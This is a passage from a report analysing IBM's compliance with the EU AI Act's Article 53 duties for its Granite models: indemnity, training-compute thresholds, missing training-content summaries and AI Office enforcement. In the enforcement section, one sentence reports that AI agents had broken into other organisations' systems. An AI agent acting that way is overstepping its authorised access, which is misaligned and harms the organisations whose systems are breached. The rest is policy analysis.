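The indemnity arguably makes disclosure less important. Many customers want to know about training data mainly because of the legal risk, which IBM has largely taken on. IBM is also best placed to reduce that risk, and uncapped liability gives it a strong financial reason to vet the data. IBM calls the indemnity "a testament to the rigor" of its development process. Hugging Face users get the same weights, so they benefit from the vetting even without the indemnity.

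IBM's indemnity helps customers whose only concern is the cost of a lawsuit, but it doesn't help rights holders. A novelist who wants to know whether IBM used her book can't find out from IBM's contract with a bank. Compensation after a lawsuit is also a poor substitute for respecting an opt-out, because EU copyright law generally requires permission before copying unless an exception applies.

The indemnity could give IBM a reason to disclose less. IBM pays only if someone brings a claim against a customer. Rights holders are unlikely to sue over copying they cannot detect, and a detailed dataset list would make it easier to detect. There is no evidence that this has influenced IBM, which published its nine-page list for Granite 3.0 while the indemnity was in force. Still, a company willing to cover its customers will not necessarily be open about its data.

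IBM's customer indemnity does not satisfy any of the four Article 53 duties. In particular, a promise to pay claims is neither a policy for identifying and respecting opt-outs nor a substitute for the public training-content summary.

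## Whether IBM met the Article 53 dates

The deadline for a Granite training-content summary depends on when IBM released the model. The Article 53 duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and a provider must meet them from the day it places a new model on the EU market. For models already on the market before 2 August 2025, the provider generally has until 2 August 2027. The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, so a provider could be in breach for up to a year before the Office could act.

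The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a package called the AI Omnibus. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the package postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The law firm Wilson Sonsini confirms that the package did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

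### Which Granite models count

In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission generally treats a model that produces text as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds an indicative threshold of 10^23 FLOP. IBM has published compute figures only for Granite 3, but compute for the other models can be estimated with the rule of thumb of six times parameters times training tokens. For Granite 4.0 Tiny and Small, the estimate counts only active parameters, because these models use only some of their parameters for each token.

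| Model | Release date | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Summary due |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.0 8B | 21 October 2024 | 8 billion | 12 trillion | 5.8×10^23 | 2 August 2027 |
| Granite 4.0 Small | 2 October 2025 | 9 billion active | 22 trillion | 1.2×10^24 | On release |
| Granite 4.0 Micro | 2 October 2025 | 3 billion | 22 trillion | 4.0×10^23 | On release |
| Granite 4.0 Tiny | 2 October 2025 | 1 billion active | 12–22 trillion | 0.7–1.3×10^23 | Unclear |
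| Granite 4.0 Nano H-1B | 28 October 2025 | 1.5 billion | 14.5 trillion | 1.3×10^23 | On release |
| Granite 4.0 Nano H-350M | 28 October 2025 | 340 million | 14.5 trillion | 3.0×10^22 | Probably never |
| Granite 4.1 3B | 29 April 2026 | 3 billion | 15 trillion | 2.7×10^23 | On release |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 29 April 2026 | 30 billion | 15 trillion | 2.7×10^24 | On release |
| Granite 4.2 3B | 25 August 2026 | 3 billion | At least 15 trillion | At least 2.7×10^23 | On release |
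| Granite 4.2 30B | 25 August 2026 | 30 billion | At least 15 trillion | At least 2.7×10^24 | On release |

The table uses each model's release date, on the assumption that IBM made the model available in the EU that day. The date for Granite 3.0 comes from noze's *Granite*. The rest of the Granite 3 series, up to 3.3, also came out before August 2025.

The conflicting token counts for Granite 4.0 affect only whether Tiny exceeds the threshold. Tiny is below it if trained on the 12 trillion tokens that IBM reported to Stanford CRFM, or on the 15 trillion that IBM gave as a planned minimum in an earlier preview, but above it if trained on the 22 trillion that The Decoder reports. Micro and Small exceed the threshold at all three figures.

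IBM released the Tiny preview before the Article 53 duties began, but the finished model probably doesn't count as released before then. The preview had been trained on only 2.5 trillion tokens, using about 1.5×10^22 FLOP, which was probably too little compute for it to count as a general-purpose model.

The smallest Nano models are also well below the threshold. IBM's *Granite-4.0-H-1B-Base* (2025) lists four training stages totaling 14.5 trillion tokens for each Nano model, so the 340-million-parameter version used less than a third of the threshold compute. The largest models in the table are below the 10^25 FLOP level for systemic risk.

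IBM's first summary was therefore due on 2 October 2025, ten weeks after the Commission published the template. If IBM had still not published any summaries by early December 2026, the one for Granite 4.0 was 14 months late, the one for Granite 4.1 was seven months late, and the one for Granite 4.2 was more than three months late.

### The search for an IBM summary

There is no official register of training-content summaries. The best evidence comes from the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin that looks for them and grades them. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) used search engines and AI search tools, then checked model repositories, providers' legal pages and technical reports by hand. They began with six prominent developers and used the European Open Source AI Index to find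 others.

In January 2026, the AI Accountability Lab assessed five documents, one of which Microsoft had not labelled as an Article 53 summary. By 7 August, the Lab had found 39 summaries and thought 20 were missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). In early December, its *GPAI Training Transparency* page listed 80 summaries and 46 models without one.

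Four of those 46 entries are Granite 4.0 H, 4.1, 4.1 Vision and 4.2. The "H" marks the hybrid models, which include Small and Tiny. The lab has found no summary from IBM for any model. Most of the other companies on the missing list, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, have published a summary for at least one of their models, but Almawave, WRITER and ServiceNow have not. Much smaller organisations than IBM, such as Poland's SpeakLeash, have published summaries, so a lack of resources is unlikely to be the reason IBM has not.

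The lab calls its list preliminary and invites corrections. It could have missed an IBM document, because summaries are hard to find. The researchers came across those of Google, Anthropic and Mistral almost by accident. The lab is less likely to have overlooked a document because of an unusual title, since it accepted Microsoft's because of its structure. Even if IBM has published a summary, one that specialists could not find after months of looking would probably breach the rules, which require summaries to be in a "clearly visible and accessible" place on the provider's website.

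Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* counted summaries for eleven models from seven providers in July 2026, none from IBM. This adds only a little support for the view that IBM had not published one. Maynard found some of the summaries through an academic survey, and listed Anthropic and Mistral as not having filed, shortly before the lab reported finding their summaries.

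The model card for Granite 4.0 Small (*granite-4.0-h-small*) neither contains nor links to a summary of training content. It describes the fine-tuning data in one sentence, as public datasets with permissive licences, internal synthetic data and some human-curated data. The Nano card has no summary either. Searches of IBM's sites found no summary for any Granite model and no reply from IBM to the lab's list.

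A summary would most likely appear in the GitHub disclosures folder for Granite 4.2, where Kili Technology found only a placeholder notice in September. IBM may have added one since, but the lab had not found it by early December.

### What the template requires

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) divides the summary into general information, data sources and data processing. It covers all stages of training, including fine-tuning. IBM has already disclosed enough to complete some fields, though much of that information concerns Granite 3.

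| Part of the template | What IBM has disclosed | What it would need to add for the newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Model names and market dates | Names and release dates | A statement of which models the summary covers |
| Amount and type of data | More than 10 trillion tokens of text; 12 supported languages | The latest date of data collection, which the Granite 4.0 cards omit |
| Large public datasets | A long list for Granite 3.0; a few names for later models | A complete list, with links |
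| Licensed and other private data | Four suppliers | Confirmation that the answer still applies |
| Data from IBM's own crawling | One crawler name; use of robots.txt | Any other crawler names, collection dates and the most-crawled domains |
| User data | No use of watsonx prompts | A clear answer for IBM's other products |
| Synthetic data | Five source models for Granite 3 | The models behind its newer synthetic data |
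| Respect for opt-outs | Use of robots.txt; signature of the Code | How it handles opt-outs in datasets that others collected |
| Removal of illegal content | A URL blocklist; filters for abusive content and malware | Confirmation that the answer still applies |

Several fields of the summary would be easy to fill in. For the amount of text, a provider ticks one of three ranges, and every Granite model in the earlier table falls in the top one, "more than 10 trillion tokens". For commercially licensed data, a provider states only whether it has licences and whether they cover text, images or other media. IBM has already gone further by naming its suppliers. Disclosing a name can also add to what the summary must contain, because a provider has to list private datasets from other third parties if they are publicly known. This could apply to the web data that IBM buys from Webhose, depending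 on whether Webhose had the right to license the underlying works.

The synthetic-data field would take more work. IBM told Stanford CRFM that it had used two Mixtral models, a Microsoft Phi model and two of its own Granite code models to generate data for Granite 3. The template requires developers to name such models and link to the models' summaries where those exist. This lets companies trace how one developer's model has shaped another's.

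IBM's documents for the newer models would not fully meet the requirements of the public-dataset field, where a provider must name and link to every large public dataset. A dataset is large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data the provider used for a given medium, such as text. For Granite 4.1, IBM names Common Crawl but mostly uses broad labels for the other data, which would not be enough. In August, the AI Accountability Lab criticised providers for naming Common Crawl without giving the version, because readers then cannot tell which pages it contained.

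#### The list of domains

As a large company, IBM would also have to publish a list of the top 10% of the domains it crawled, measured by how much content it took from each. IBM has published no such list for Granite. It has estimated the share of its documents on subjects such as finance and news, but a newspaper could not tell from those percentages whether IBM had crawled its site.

Even a complete list would leave out many of the websites used to train Granite, because it covers only pages that IBM crawled or had someone crawl on its behalf. Common Crawl, the source of much of the Granite 4.1 data, counts as a public dataset, so a publisher whose pages reached IBM through it might never appear on the list. The Commission recommends that providers tell rights holders on request whether they used content from an unlisted domain, but this is voluntary.

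Other companies have struggled with this field or avoided it. As of August, the lab had found no provider that listed the specific websites it crawled. It gave most summaries a C for transparency and lower grades for usefulness. If IBM published a summary without the domains, it would match much of the industry, but the summary would still be incomplete.

### Why IBM's existing disclosures are not enough

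Article 53(1)(d) requires a summary "according to a template provided by the AI Office", and the European Commission confirms that using the template is mandatory. IBM's other disclosures do not satisfy this requirement, though they are reasonable evidence of its general openness. IBM could argue that it has already told the public more than the template requires, because it has published exact token counts for several models and the data mix for Granite 4.1, while the template requires only broad size ranges and no mix.

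The provider must also publish the summary by the time the model reaches the market, on its own website and wherever it distributes the model. IBM Research names Hugging Face, Ollama and GitHub as download sites for Granite 4.2, and IBM also sells access to Granite through watsonx.ai. An answer on Stanford's website does not appear in any of those places. A photographer or publisher would have to know that the Stanford questionnaire existed, combine its answers with a technical paper and several model cards, and work out which facts applied to which model.

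That last step is the hardest because IBM's fullest disclosures are about Granite 3, whose summary is not due until August 2027.

IBM may not need a full training-data summary for every release. It can use one summary for several models if the contents would be identical. If a later version has extra training data, its summary can cover just that data and link to the original model's summary. IBM built Granite 4.2 on the Granite 4.1 base models, so a short summary of the extra data might be enough, but that summary would need a Granite 4.1 summary to link to.

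### Enforcement so far

Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation and require corrective measures. In serious cases it can ask a provider to withdraw a model from the market. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For IBM the limit would be 3%, because its turnover exceeds €500 million.

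According to Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues". It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, the day before IBM released Granite 4.2. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office now expects providers to have their documentation ready. The Office has also opened a complaint tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers, so a company that builds on Granite can report a missing document.

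Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes two sets of requests. One asked some developers of the most advanced models about security. In the other, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered earlier informal questions about copyright. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) quotes a spokesman as saying the recipients were in the US, Europe and Asia.

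We found no public report that names IBM as a recipient of an information request, and Virkkunen did not identify the companies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) says that Euronews named OpenAI and Anthropic in October, but in connection with AI agents that had broken into other organisations' systems. IBM seems to fit Virkkunen's description of a developer without a published form. But the Commission did not contact every provider and had already been in close dialogue with some, so IBM may have received a request, dealt with the matter informally or heard nothing.

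A company that received a request has to answer it. If it does not, the Commission can send a second request and then fine the company for failing to reply. That fine would be separate from any penalty for the missing summary. None of these reports mentions a fine against any company.

### The four duties for Granite

Whether IBM met the Article 53 dates depends on the duty and the Granite generation. The table leaves out the smallest Nano models, which probably have no Article 53 duties, and Granite 4.0 Tiny, whose status is unclear.

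| Article 53 duty | Granite 3 | Granite 4.0, 4.1 and 4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Technical documentation | Not yet due; possibly exempt | Possibly exempt; otherwise not shown |
| (b) Information for downstream providers | Not yet due; possibly exempt | Possibly exempt; otherwise only partly shown |
| (c) Copyright policy | Not yet due | Not shown |
| (d) Training-content summary | Not yet due | Apparently not met |

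Outsiders cannot tell whether IBM met the date for technical documentation, because the open-source exemption may apply and IBM could keep any file confidential. IBM's model cards do provide some of the information for downstream providers, but IBM still has not published a contact for requesting the rest.

IBM has needed a copyright policy since it released Granite 4.0 in October 2025, even though Granite 3 has a later deadline. Its disclosures about crawling and filtering suggest that it has at least some of the necessary procedures, but do not show whether it has a full policy.

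IBM has to publish the training-content summary, so the failure to find one is much stronger evidence of a breach than the lack of a public copyright policy. Unless there is a summary that the lab and other searches did not find, IBM has missed the date for Granite 4.0, 4.1 and 4.2.

IBM has until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for Granite 3. If it cannot recover some of the information despite its best efforts, it may leave gaps as long as it states and justifies them. The summary for Granite 3.0 should need few gaps, because IBM has already named so many datasets.
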